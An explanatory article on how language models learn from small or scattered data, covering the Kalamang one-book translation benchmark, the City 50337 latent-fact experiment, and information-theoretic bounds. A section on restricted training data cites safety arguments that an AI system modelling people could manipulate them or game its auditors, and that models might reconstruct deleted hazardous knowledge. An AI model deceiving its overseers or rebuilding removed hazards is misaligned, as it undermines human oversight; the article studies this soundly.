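# How much AI models can learn from little or scattered data: new languages, unstated facts and restricted training sets

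## What it means to learn from little data

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, and they usually perform best on the languages and subjects most common in those collections. Two findings from 2024 concern models that had little information to learn from. In one, a model translated English into Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book that researchers had put in its prompt (the text a model receives along with a request). In the other, researchers trained a model on distances between known cities and a place they labelled "City 50337". When asked what City 50337 was, the model often answered Paris, although no single training document identified it.

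People disagree about how good the Kalamang translations were. In *Our next-generation model* (2024), Google's announcement of its Gemini 1.5 model, Pichai and Hassabis put them "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) describe the translations from this line of work as much better than nothing but worse than those of that person, who did not speak Kalamang either.

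Whichever reading is right, the short description of each finding leaves out most of what the model had to work with. Both models had already been trained on a very large body of text, and most of the interest and confusion is about how much of each result came from the new material and how much from the earlier training.

### How a model comes to know things

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and a training algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make its next prediction slightly better. After training on enough text, a model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-AI pretrained its two newest models at the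 time on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it changes the same weights that pretraining set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a general model that developers train further on a large set of radiological images. The City 50337 experiment fine-tuned a model on sentences about distances.

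In-context learning changes no weights. The model uses material in the prompt and retains nothing from it once that text is gone. A simple example is a model correctly giving the Kalamang word for fish after reading "*sor* means fish" in its prompt. The grammar-book experiment did the same on a much larger scale, so it needed a model that could accept a very long prompt. Gemini 1.5 could take up to a million tokens at once.

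A model given a book in its prompt can go back to any page while it works on a sentence. During fine-tuning, the model processes each document separately, and each one changes the weights slightly. The documents are no longer available when the model is asked a question, so it can use only what is already in its weights.

A model may also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that writes out its steps first states that Swift was born in 1989, and can then identify that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. A model told to answer immediately has to combine the two facts internally. This is out-of-context reasoning if both facts come from training and neither is in the prompt. Safety researchers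 care about it partly because it leaves no written steps for a human to check.

The last term is the latent fact, which the data imply but never state. A year of receipts from one café can reveal that it closes on Mondays, though no receipt mentions closing. In the City 50337 data, the latent fact is that the city is Paris. Suppose one document gives the city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The city could then be anywhere on a circle on the globe. A second distance, from another city, usually narrows the circle to two points, and a third normally picks out one of them. (This assumes exact distances, and the real ones contained some error.) The information needed to locate the city is therefore spread over several documents, and no sentence in them states the location.

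### Small new data, large prior knowledge

Marginal data are easy to confuse with prior knowledge. Marginal data are the new data that someone supplies for one task, such as the grammar book or the list of distances. Prior knowledge is the information and assumptions in the model before it receives the new data.

Both experiments used little new data. The Kalamang grammar runs to about 500 pages, and Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, counted just under 100,000 tokens in the version they used. The model that identified Paris was trained on roughly 5,000 short statements about it. The grammar is about one part in 330 million of DeepSeek's pretraining corpus of 33 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because the translating model was Google's and the two counts use different units, but the grammar would still be a tiny fraction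 of the corpus after correcting for these differences.

"The model learned to translate Kalamang from one book" could mean that one book is enough to add Kalamang to a system that already handles English and many other languages, or that one book is enough to learn a language from scratch. The experiment tests only the first claim, though people who quote it sometimes seem to have the second in mind. Any figure for data efficiency, or how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of data, is similarly close to meaningless without some account of what the learner had beforehand.

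Two learners could receive the same grammar book. One reads English and has studied linguistics. The other is patient, has a perfect memory and can compare marks on a page, but knows no language.

Both learners open the book at an example that Aycock and colleagues reproduce. The Kalamang sentence begins *bal se sor=at na*. A row of labels below it gives "dog" for *bal*, "fish" for *sor*, "OBJ" for *at* and "consume" for *na*, followed by an English translation about a dog that ate a fish. The first learner can infer a surprising amount from this. "OBJ" is short for "object", so *at* probably marks the thing that the verb acts on. The verb comes after the object, whereas in English it would come before. It also helps to know that a dog is more likely to eat a fish than the reverse. The learner can then try the same ending on other nouns and the same word order in other sentences.

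The second learner sees three rows of marks. With enough patience, it might notice that *bal* tends to appear near "dog". But the English in the book is as foreign to it as the Kalamang, so it can't understand the explanations or the abbreviations. It has to work out both languages at once from about 100,000 words, without knowing that the marks refer to anything. It might make some progress, but it would not learn enough to produce a usable translation of a new sentence.

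Both learners get the same marginal data, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from prior knowledge. The first learner needs linguistics as well as English because, as Aycock and colleagues note, the book was written to describe the language for theoretical linguists, not to teach beginners. A pretrained model is much closer to the first learner than to the second. It has been trained on English, on other languages with object markers and verbs that come late in the sentence, and very likely on grammatical descriptions of some of those languages.

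How much a model relies on prior knowledge when translating depends on the direction. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), a paper on invented languages, points out that a model translating into a widely written language has a good grasp of what sentences in that language look like, so it can assemble something sensible once it has the meanings of the source words. In the other direction, it must build sentences in a language it hardly knows. A single score for "translation" can therefore mislead, since translation into English relies more on what the model already knew.

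Identifying City 50337 as Paris also depends on prior knowledge. To get from distances to a name, a model needs to know roughly where Sydney is and which city lies where the distances meet. A learner without any geography could at best place City 50337 relative to other labels. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) deliberately tested for this knowledge by including questions about typical food in City 50337, which no list of distances could answer.

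The marginal data still contributes to what the model learns. The label "City 50337" contains a random number, so the model could not have linked it to Paris during pretraining and must have learned whatever it got right about the label from the new documents. The case of Kalamang is a little less certain, because some of the language's published grammar and dictionary could in principle have been in a pretraining corpus. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test material, or the supposedly unknown language or fact.

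Prior knowledge can also get in the way. Petty and colleagues raise the possibility that a model given a grammar in its prompt ignores it and produces word sequences that resemble a better-documented language from its training. If the two languages are similar, the output may even look right, so a correct translation alone doesn't show that the model used the grammar.

### When developers leave a subject out

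This matters in practice because a model might be able to rebuild a subject that developers have removed from its training data, using what remains. Treutlein and colleagues raise this concern about hazardous knowledge. A developer might delete every passage that states some dangerous fact about making pathogens but leave descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedure that hint at it. In their experiment, Paris represents the deleted fact, and the distances represent the remaining hints.

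A restricted AI system is one whose training data deliberately leave out a subject. Some safety researchers think that subject should be human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that a system with a good psychological model of people is better able to manipulate them. They also argue that its work is harder to audit, because it may have learned what looks good to the auditor instead of what is good. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a related proposal to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it is less able to trick the people overseeing it.

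Such a plan would make a system the second learner for one subject while keeping it a first learner for the rest. But that subject may not be cleanly separable from the others. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them, and a design problem such as a city's transport system carries much more.

The two opening findings don't prove that the plan would fail. The model that named Paris had already learned about the city and only had to link it to a label, while the one that translated Kalamang was adding a language to those it had already learned. A system whose training data contained nothing about people would lack both the category itself and the related knowledge that made the other two inferences easy. It might still form the category from indirect traces, but that is a different and probably harder task. Real removal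 is rarely complete, though, and a system trained on a few stray passages about people would be in a position more like the first model's. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how much information about people remains in the training data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory lets us work out how much evidence an ideal reasoner with given starting assumptions would need to single out an answer. This sets a limit on learning, since no reasoner, however intelligent, can choose between two answers from the data alone if the data fit both equally well. But theory cannot show that any existing model comes near this limit.

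Experiments with prompts give researchers close control over the new material. They can remove the example sentences or the explanations and see how much worse the model does. But they usually cannot control what the model saw in pretraining. One way around this is to invent the language, as Petty and colleagues do with artificial grammars and made-up vocabularies, but the result is simpler than any natural language.

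Experiments with further training test the worry about scattered hints more directly, because the model has to combine documents that it can no longer consult. Their weakness is that researchers build the dataset around the unstated fact. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training data would be more varied and full of irrelevant documents, which might make the inference harder, but they add that the greater variety could also help.

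A model's answers alone often don't show why it succeeded or failed at learning from little data. Studies of model internals examine the numerical activity inside the network as it works, for instance to check whether an intermediate fact is present before the answer appears. They can distinguish a model that never had the fact from one that had it but did not use it. Most such studies cover only a few models on narrow tasks.

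Researchers can know everything a model has seen only if it was trained from scratch on limited text. They can also compare it with a matched control, a model trained in the same way except for the data being tested, so that any difference between the two comes from those data. Such experiments provide the most direct evidence available on what restricted systems can learn. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so experimenters work with much smaller models. When a small model fails to reconstruct a missing subject, it is hard to know whether the data were insufficient or the model was not capable enough.

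Researchers can't test models that nobody has built, so conclusions about more capable models have to rest on argument. The disagreement is mostly about two premises: how much a stronger reasoner could extract from the same traces, and how thoroughly developers could remove those traces.

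## How much evidence an inference needs in principle

Inference can be seen as a process of elimination. A reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, and each observation removes some of them or makes them less likely. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the list. Twenty yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining possibilities evenly can identify one object among about a million (2²⁰). In general, identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits.

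Hypotheses are rarely equally likely at the start. One that starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about ten bits of evidence to reach even odds, while one that starts at 1 in 4 needs fewer than two. Prior knowledge can therefore reduce the evidence a reasoner needs, sometimes to almost nothing. The counts below are for an ideal reasoner.

### Breaking a cipher

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied this kind of count to ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a fixed key. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so finding the right one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information.

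The evidence comes from redundancy, which is how predictable the rules and habits of a language make its text. Shannon's example is that *u* always follows *q* in English words, so a writer could leave out the *u* without losing anything. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of each other, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. In meaningful English a letter carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter measures how severely each letter tests a guessed key, since a wrong key usually turns the message into gibberish. The length at which only one reading should remain is

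88.4 bits ÷ 3.2 bits per letter ≈ 28 letters.

Shannon called this the unicity distance. For a message of L letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still give readable English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2L). At 20 letters that is some 22 million keys. At 28 letters it is below one, and at 40 it is about one in a trillion. (A 28-letter message won't contain every letter of the alphabet, so parts of the key may stay unknown even when the message is readable.)

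The 3.2 bits per letter have to come from the codebreaker's knowledge of English. Someone who knows no English has no reason to prefer the reading RIVER to SXOOS, so they could never eliminate a wrong key, however much of the message they intercepted. The learner who opened the Kalamang grammar without knowing any language was in much the same position.

### Locating a city and testing a coin

Naming one of 10,000 cities takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Suppose the cities are spread evenly over the globe and a reasoner receives distances from known places to the city, each accurate to within 100 km. Each distance then places the city in a ring 200 km wide. At a distance of 10,000 km, the ring covers about 1.6% of the Earth's surface and contains about 160 of the cities, so this distance supplies six bits. A second, well-placed ring crosses the first in two small patches, which together contain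 one or two cities. A third distance brings the total to a little over 13 bits.

With errors of up to 300 km, each patch is nine times as large, so three distances still leave about seven cities. More measurements can make up for this if their errors are independent, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Nine rough distances are therefore roughly as informative as one that is three times as precise, and around 27 would be enough here. The 5,000 or so statements about City 50337 in *Connecting the Dots* were far more than were needed, so the model's difficulty with the task did not come from a shortage of information.

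Real cities cluster, so some are harder to tell apart. But a reasoner who expects the answer to be one of the world's 100 most famous cities needs only 6.6 bits. That expectation would help if the answer were Paris but mislead if it were a small town nearby.

Even two hypotheses can be hard to tell apart if they predict almost the same thing. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8. A head is 8/7 times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the 0.7 coin, and a tail is 2/3 times as likely. On average, one flip gives only about 0.04 bits of evidence.

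To work out how many flips are enough, consider the rule "guess 0.8 if more than 75% of the flips are heads". By chance, the share of heads in n flips varies around its true value with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.21 for one coin and 0.16 for the other, or 0.185 on average. The true value is always 0.05 away from the cut-off. For the guess to be right 90% of the time, that gap has to equal 1.28 standard deviations, because a bell curve has 10% of its area beyond that point on one side. So

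0.05 = 1.28 × √(0.185/n), which gives n = 1.28² × 0.185 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 121.2.

Rounding up gives 122 flips, the same minimum that *Connecting the Dots* gives for its coin task. These flips provide between 4.5 and 5 bits on average, while odds of nine to one correspond to about three bits. The extra bits allow for an unlucky run of flips. If the second coin had a bias of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the same calculation would give more than 500 flips.

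The evidence an inference needs therefore depends on how poorly the wrong candidates fit the data, as well as on how many candidates there are. Twenty-eight letters are enough to choose among 4 × 10²⁶ keys because the wrong keys fit the text so badly. Choosing between just two coins takes over a hundred flips because the wrong coin fits the results almost as well as the right one.

### When the information is there but the answer is out of reach

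The counts so far have ignored the computation needed to find the answer. Parity sums show how much this can matter. Suppose there are n hidden bits, and each observation tells us whether the sum of a known subset of them is even or odd. With three hidden bits there are eight possible assignments. Learning that x₁ + x₂ is odd leaves four. Learning that x₂ + x₃ is even leaves two, and learning that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd leaves one, with x₁ = 1 and the others 0. Each independent equation halves the number of possible assignments, so n of them determine n bits.

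The computation is also easy without errors. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together until unknowns cancel, solves m equations in d unknowns in time proportional to md², as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. For 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, that is about a billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

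Now suppose that each parity is wrong with probability 10%. This is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), which *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines as finding the hidden bits from equations that are each true only with some fixed probability above one half. Each noisy equation still carries about 0.53 bits of information, so in principle around 1,900 equations determine 1,000 hidden bits, which is less than twice as many as would be needed without noise.

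But errors in the equations ruin elimination, because adding equations together also adds their errors. The sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and elimination with 1,000 unknowns adds together hundreds. A solver could instead pick 1,000 equations and assume they are all true, but this works less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts.

Substitution ciphers also have an enormous number of keys, yet people solve them as newspaper puzzles, because a partly correct key produces some recognisable fragments of words that the solver can build on. In noisy parity, by contrast, a candidate answer with a single wrong bit predicts the parities of random sums no better than chance, so a searcher can't tell that it is close.

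Researchers assume that the problem is hard but have not proved it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no randomized algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of bits can recover the secret with a constant chance of success. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) still calls it a foundational assumption of cryptography.

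Some related hardness assumptions failed that autumn. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm, found by an AI model, that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. In November, an AI was reported to have discovered a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two relatives of noisy parity on which new encryption standards depend. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) describes that algorithm as still impractical and says that generic LWE, which lacks special algebraic structure, apparently remains unbroken. Neither result gives an efficient algorithm for noisy parity, but they make it less safe to infer that no fast method exists from the fact that nobody knows one.

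Generic LWE (learning with errors) uses the same kind of equations, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number and errors that are usually small. It shows the gap between having enough data to determine an answer and being able to compute it. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that, for certain ranges of modulus and error, needs barely more equations than unknowns. But its running time is 2 raised to a power of order n/ln ln n, where n is the number of unknowns, which grows almost exponentially.

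Extra data can sometimes replace computation. In a sparse version of noisy parity, each equation involves only three of the n hidden bits, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time with more than about n^1.5 equations. For 1,000 bits that is about 32,000 equations, many times the number needed in principle to determine the bits. Similarly, a fact that developers try to delete from training data might be infeasible to extract from a handful of hints, even if they determine it, but easy to find from thousands of overlapping hints.

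### The right answer has to be on the list

Every count above also assumes that the correct answer is on the list of candidates. If the coin were fair, the rule with the 75% cut-off would still give 0.7, and more flips would only make that wrong answer more likely. If City 50337 were an Antarctic base missing from the list of 10,000 cities, even perfect distances would not be enough to name it.

A reasoner can avoid this by listing every hypothesis it can describe and giving longer descriptions lower starting probabilities. A hypothesis that takes 5,000 bits to write down then needs roughly 5,000 bits of evidence. Prior knowledge reduces the evidence needed by shortening descriptions. For example, "Paris" is a very short hypothesis for a model that already knows the city. In thought experiments where a superintelligence works out physics from a few webcam frames, the theory must also be on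 its list, and searching the list must be feasible.

### Translation with no parallel sentences

Shannon's codebreaker needs only the ciphertext and a knowledge of English, and never sees a message next to its translation. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether the same approach could work for a whole language, with sperm whales as the motivating case. The learner has transcribed recordings of the unknown language but no parallel sentences (sentences paired with translations).

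In this theory, a correct translation is whatever an imaginary "mermaid", fluent in both English and the whales' language, would write. The theory assumes that this correct translator belongs to a known family of candidates and never gives two different messages the same translation. The learner also has a prior, here a score for how plausible any English text is as a translation of something a whale might communicate. A language model could help provide these scores. GPT-3, for instance, gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The learner picks the candidate translator whose output is most plausible overall. The theory doesn't require the unknown language to resemble English, or whales to discuss the same subjects as people.

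In their "common nonsense" model, a fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in any language, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is then

error = O( ln|Θ| ÷ (α × min(m, |T|)) ).

Here |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, m is the number of messages the learner has, and |T| is roughly the number of different messages in the language. The O means "up to a constant factor". More messages reduce the error, while more candidate translators or a smaller share of nonsense increases it.

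A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. If a translator gets a fraction ε of messages wrong, and each wrong translation has a chance α of being nonsense, which exposes the translator, then it gets through m messages undetected with probability of about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| candidates, the learner can expect to have exposed every translator this bad once αεm exceeds ln|Θ|, so the remaining error is around ln|Θ|/(αm). This is close to Shannon's calculation, with the translator as the key and α as the redundancy.

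For comparison, the classic bound for a learner that has parallel sentences is proportional to ln|Θ|/m, where m is the number of messages. Lacking parallel sentences therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 1/α. If a tenth of possible texts were nonsense, the learner would need roughly ten times as many messages. The bound stops improving when m reaches |T|, the number of distinct messages. If a species had only 50 distinct calls, recording more than 50 messages wouldn't improve the bound.

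Their other model gives language some internal structure. In their example, the learner knows four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). It also has three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* appears in all three, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English one, so the two match. *Eog* also appears with *siarc*, so it matches "salmon", and *bennog* matches "herring".

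Goldwasser and colleagues represent such facts as a network of n English concepts, each with an average of d links to others. The unknown language uses r of those concepts, and α now measures how far the two networks agree. The error is at most of order

log n ÷ (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n ÷ m).

The second term shrinks as the learner collects more messages, but the first doesn't, because it represents ambiguities that no amount of text can remove, such as two groups of animals with exactly the same pattern of who eats whom. Only richer connections or more agreement between the networks reduce it. A more complex language can therefore be easier to translate, because its words are more closely connected to each other. The paper's simulations with randomly generated networks of about ten concepts showed this effect.

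Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that these languages are deliberately artificial. They also note that finding the most plausible translator is computationally intractable in the worst case, so their bounds cover only the information needed, not the computation. The theory helps much more with a language that has a lot of recorded text than with one like Kalamang, which has little text of any kind. A learner with a Kalamang grammar instead gets explanations and parallel sentences, which eliminate wrong translations far faster.

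### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The same reasoning may explain how a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish", although the prompt never states that the topic is nationality.

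Their explanation begins with pretraining. Documents have themes that persist from sentence to sentence, and a model that can infer the theme will predict the next word better. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this underlying pattern a concept. Given a prompt, the model in effect asks which concept would have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer:

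P(concept | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | concept) × P(concept).

Once the model has read the prompt, the probability of a concept is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how well it predicts the prompt. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by these probabilities.

A good prior reduces the number of examples a model needs. In an invented case, a model is choosing among 1,000 equally likely concepts, and each example is eight times as probable under the right concept as under any other. After five examples, the right concept has a probability of 97%. If pretraining had already given it a 10% chance, three examples would raise it to 98%. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a related bound from later work: the error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the data and τ is the length of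 the context. Going from a thousand components to a million only doubles the bound, and doubling the context length returns it to its original value.

Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prediction becomes as good as possible given enough examples. One condition is that each example must carry more evidence about the concept than the prompt's odd format takes away (biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi"). Another is that the right concept must belong to the family of concepts that generated the pretraining documents. On this account, examples in a prompt only select a concept the model already has. The theory can still cover an unfamiliar language if the family includes a more general concept, such as "translate using the rules given above", but the proof doesn't show that real models have one.

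They also trained small models on synthetic text with this structure. The models learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. Removing the hidden concepts from the training text showed that this ability depended on them. Other results fit the theory less well. Larger models learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training text equally well, and the order of the examples affected the answers, which would not happen if the models treated the examples as an unordered set.

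A more direct criticism appears in *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior estimates for statistical work. It cites evidence that these models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, a reasoner's forecast should not drift in a direction the reasoner could have predicted. Suppose a reasoner gives the next coin flip a 60% chance of heads, and would move to 62% after seeing heads and to 57% after tails. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by 60% and 40%, is still 60%, so the property holds. A model whose forecasts drift on average as it reads its own simulated flips isn't doing exact Bayesian inference, whatever its prior.

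Models may still behave somewhat like Bayesian reasoners on some tasks, and *AutoElicit* tests whether they do, one task at a time. A good prior probably still helps too, because it depends only on the model favouring the right kind of answer before it reads the examples. But there is no longer any guarantee that a real model will need as few examples as the formula implies, or that more examples will always bring it closer to the truth.

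## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang gave researchers an unusual chance to test how much a model can learn from a small, known set of materials. About 130 people speak the language, in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off western New Guinea. *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2022) is based on eleven months of fieldwork and more than 15 hours of recorded speech.

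In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three others turned this material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). A model usually gets more than the book. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long documents, lists a plain-text version of the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 parallel sentences, though Aycock and colleagues count 400. Few models in 2023 could fit all of this in a prompt, so the benchmark's creators also made shorter versions of the book. One has about 50,000 tokens and is mostly the word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, such as stems and endings. Another has about 100,000 tokens and contains the chapters they thought most useful for translation.

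The test has only 50 sentences in each direction. Researchers still use it, and in September 2026 *Cartridges++* scored models on the same 50 Kalamang-to-English sentences.

### How chrF works

Most of the published scores use chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference contains *sorat* ("fish" with an object ending) and the model writes *sor*. The two-character runs in the reference are *so*, *or*, *ra* and *at*, and the model's word contains the first two. Everything the model wrote is correct, so its precision is 1. It produced only half of what was needed, so its recall is 0.5. chrF combines the two in a way that gives recall more weight:

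5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall) = 2.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.56,

or 56 on the scale of 0 to 100. The full score does this for a whole test set, with runs of one to six characters. chrF++ adds matches of single words and pairs of words, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

chrF gives partial credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending, which suits a language with many endings. But useless translations also score above zero. Models given no Kalamang material score between 6 and 20 when translating into Kalamang, because some letters overlap by chance and the models can copy names.

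### One sentence and its gloss

Linguists call the row of labels under the Kalamang words in the dog-and-fish example an interlinear gloss. It has one label for each morpheme. Here is the whole sentence, with each word beside its gloss:

| Kalamang | Gloss |
|---|---|
| bal | dog |
| se | IAM |
| sor=at | fish=OBJ |
| na | consume |
| ma | 3SG |
| se | IAM |
| nan=i | consume=PLNL |
| koyet | finish |

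The book's translation is "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." IAM stands for "iamitive", a marker that means something like "already", and it follows the subject in both halves. *Ma* is the third person singular, "he" or "she". *Nan* is another form of *na*, "eat", and the *=i* after it is a predicate linker, which joins it to the next verb, *koyet*, "finish". Visser's 2020 thesis, also titled *A grammar of Kalamang*, treats *koyet* as a regular way of marking a completed action. Word for word, the sentence is roughly "dog already fish eat, he already eat finish".

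A reader might also come across *bal se sor=at koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish", and a sentence in which *an=at* means "me". They could then form *bal se an=at koraru*, "The dog has bitten me", without reading any explanation. Explanations should help more where examples are scarce. Visser stresses that Kalamang endings attach to a whole noun phrase, not to the noun itself. Without that explanation, someone who had seen *=at* only on single nouns would have to guess where it goes in "the big fish".

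### Gemini 1.5 and the person who read the same book

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the early scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The best of the first models scored 45.8 chrF, while a human learner scored 57.0. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, the learner, Tanzer, read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, with the sentence pairs and the Internet for reference.

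In February 2024 Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1. In its announcement, Google claimed parity with a human learner only for translation from English into Kalamang. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, singled out the result in a post on X. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so.

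Google's human ratings came instead from the learner, who was not fluent and rated both the model's translations and their own. Aycock and colleagues object that this could bias the comparison. The direction of any bias is hard to tell, since the learner might favour familiar phrasings or miss mistakes that they and the model had both made. Aycock and colleagues also object that the human could learn from the test. Someone who works through 50 Kalamang sentences can use a word in one to make sense of another, which would make the human score too high.

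The chrF scores don't depend on the rater, but the test is small enough to make them uncertain. Shaw and colleagues later ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the same task and repeatedly resampled the test sentences to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a standard deviation of about three points. A lead of 59.1 to 57.0 is smaller than that, so the scores support Google's phrase "similar level" but not Shaw and colleagues' "better than human". The human score also comes from a single person, who had no teacher and no speaker to talk to.

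### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains both translated example sentences and explanations of how the language works. Google's result doesn't show which of these the model used. Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately.

They extracted every glossed example and every translated word or phrase from the book, using its formatting as a guide. This gave about 18,000 tokens of examples. The other 81,000 tokens were explanation, though the prose still mentions many Kalamang words in passing. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had tested, different parts of the book and merged the two test sets into one of 100 sentences. These are their chrF++ scores:

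| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Sentence pairs from the book, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Sentence pairs from the book, without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| A few sentence pairs chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
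| Whole book, word list and training pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Sentence pairs, word list and training pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

(These scores are not comparable with Google's 59.1, which came from a stronger model, a different metric and only half of the sentences.)

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, so the 81,000 tokens of explanation added nothing measurable. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 chrF points higher than the examples. Most of that lead disappeared when Aycock and colleagues put the sentence pairs and their glosses into a clean list, which scored 33.7. They also cite a finding that two systems must differ by about three chrF points before 90% of people agree on which is better. The explanations alone were clearly better than nothing, but scored well below the examples in both directions.

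The test sentence *Ma kaleuna ning* means "He has a kidney-disease." With no material, the model translated it as "You are very kind." With the examples it produced "He is sick", and with the whole book "He/She is not sick." For a longer sentence about planing wood and chopping a keel, the model got the general sense with either the examples or the whole book, but with the explanations alone it produced a sentence about someone asking for a drink. Another sentence mentions a person named Camat. With the whole book, the model wrongly filled a gap in the new data from its prior knowledge, reading the name as the Indonesian word *camat*, which means a district officer.

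### How much of this is vocabulary?

To explain the scores, Aycock and colleagues propose that a prompt helps to the extent that it contains the words needed for the translation. Of the 374 different words on the Kalamang side of the test, 203 do not appear in the book in that exact form. A learner could derive some of these by adding an ending to a known stem, but could not work out an unrelated noun from the rules of grammar.

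To test the explanation, they measured what share of the test vocabulary each of 17 prompt settings covered and fitted a straight line to the scores. Coverage accounted for 84% of the variation into Kalamang and 87% into English. Their published figures for the Kalamang direction give a line of approximately

score = 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage (in percent).

The whole book covers 45.7% of the vocabulary and the examples cover 41.4%, so the line predicts a gap of 1.6 points between them. The observed gap was 3.6 points. The remaining two points are well within the scatter around the line, which is why Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations give no significant advantage. However, a test of 100 sentences could not detect a benefit of a point or two, so the result does not rule out a small one.

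Vocabulary can't fully explain the scores, either. Two prompts in the table have the same coverage, 46.3%, but very different scores. The full list of sentence pairs without glosses scored 26.6 into Kalamang. A prompt with a few relevant pairs for each word of the sentence scored 38.9, higher than the whole book, with less than a hundredth of the text. Adding glosses to the full list raised its score by seven points, even though it lowered the measured coverage (*sor=at* no longer matches *sorat*). Glosses contain grammatical information, such as which word is the object and what each ending does. The model may therefore have used grammar when it came as labels on an example, but not when it came as several pages of prose.

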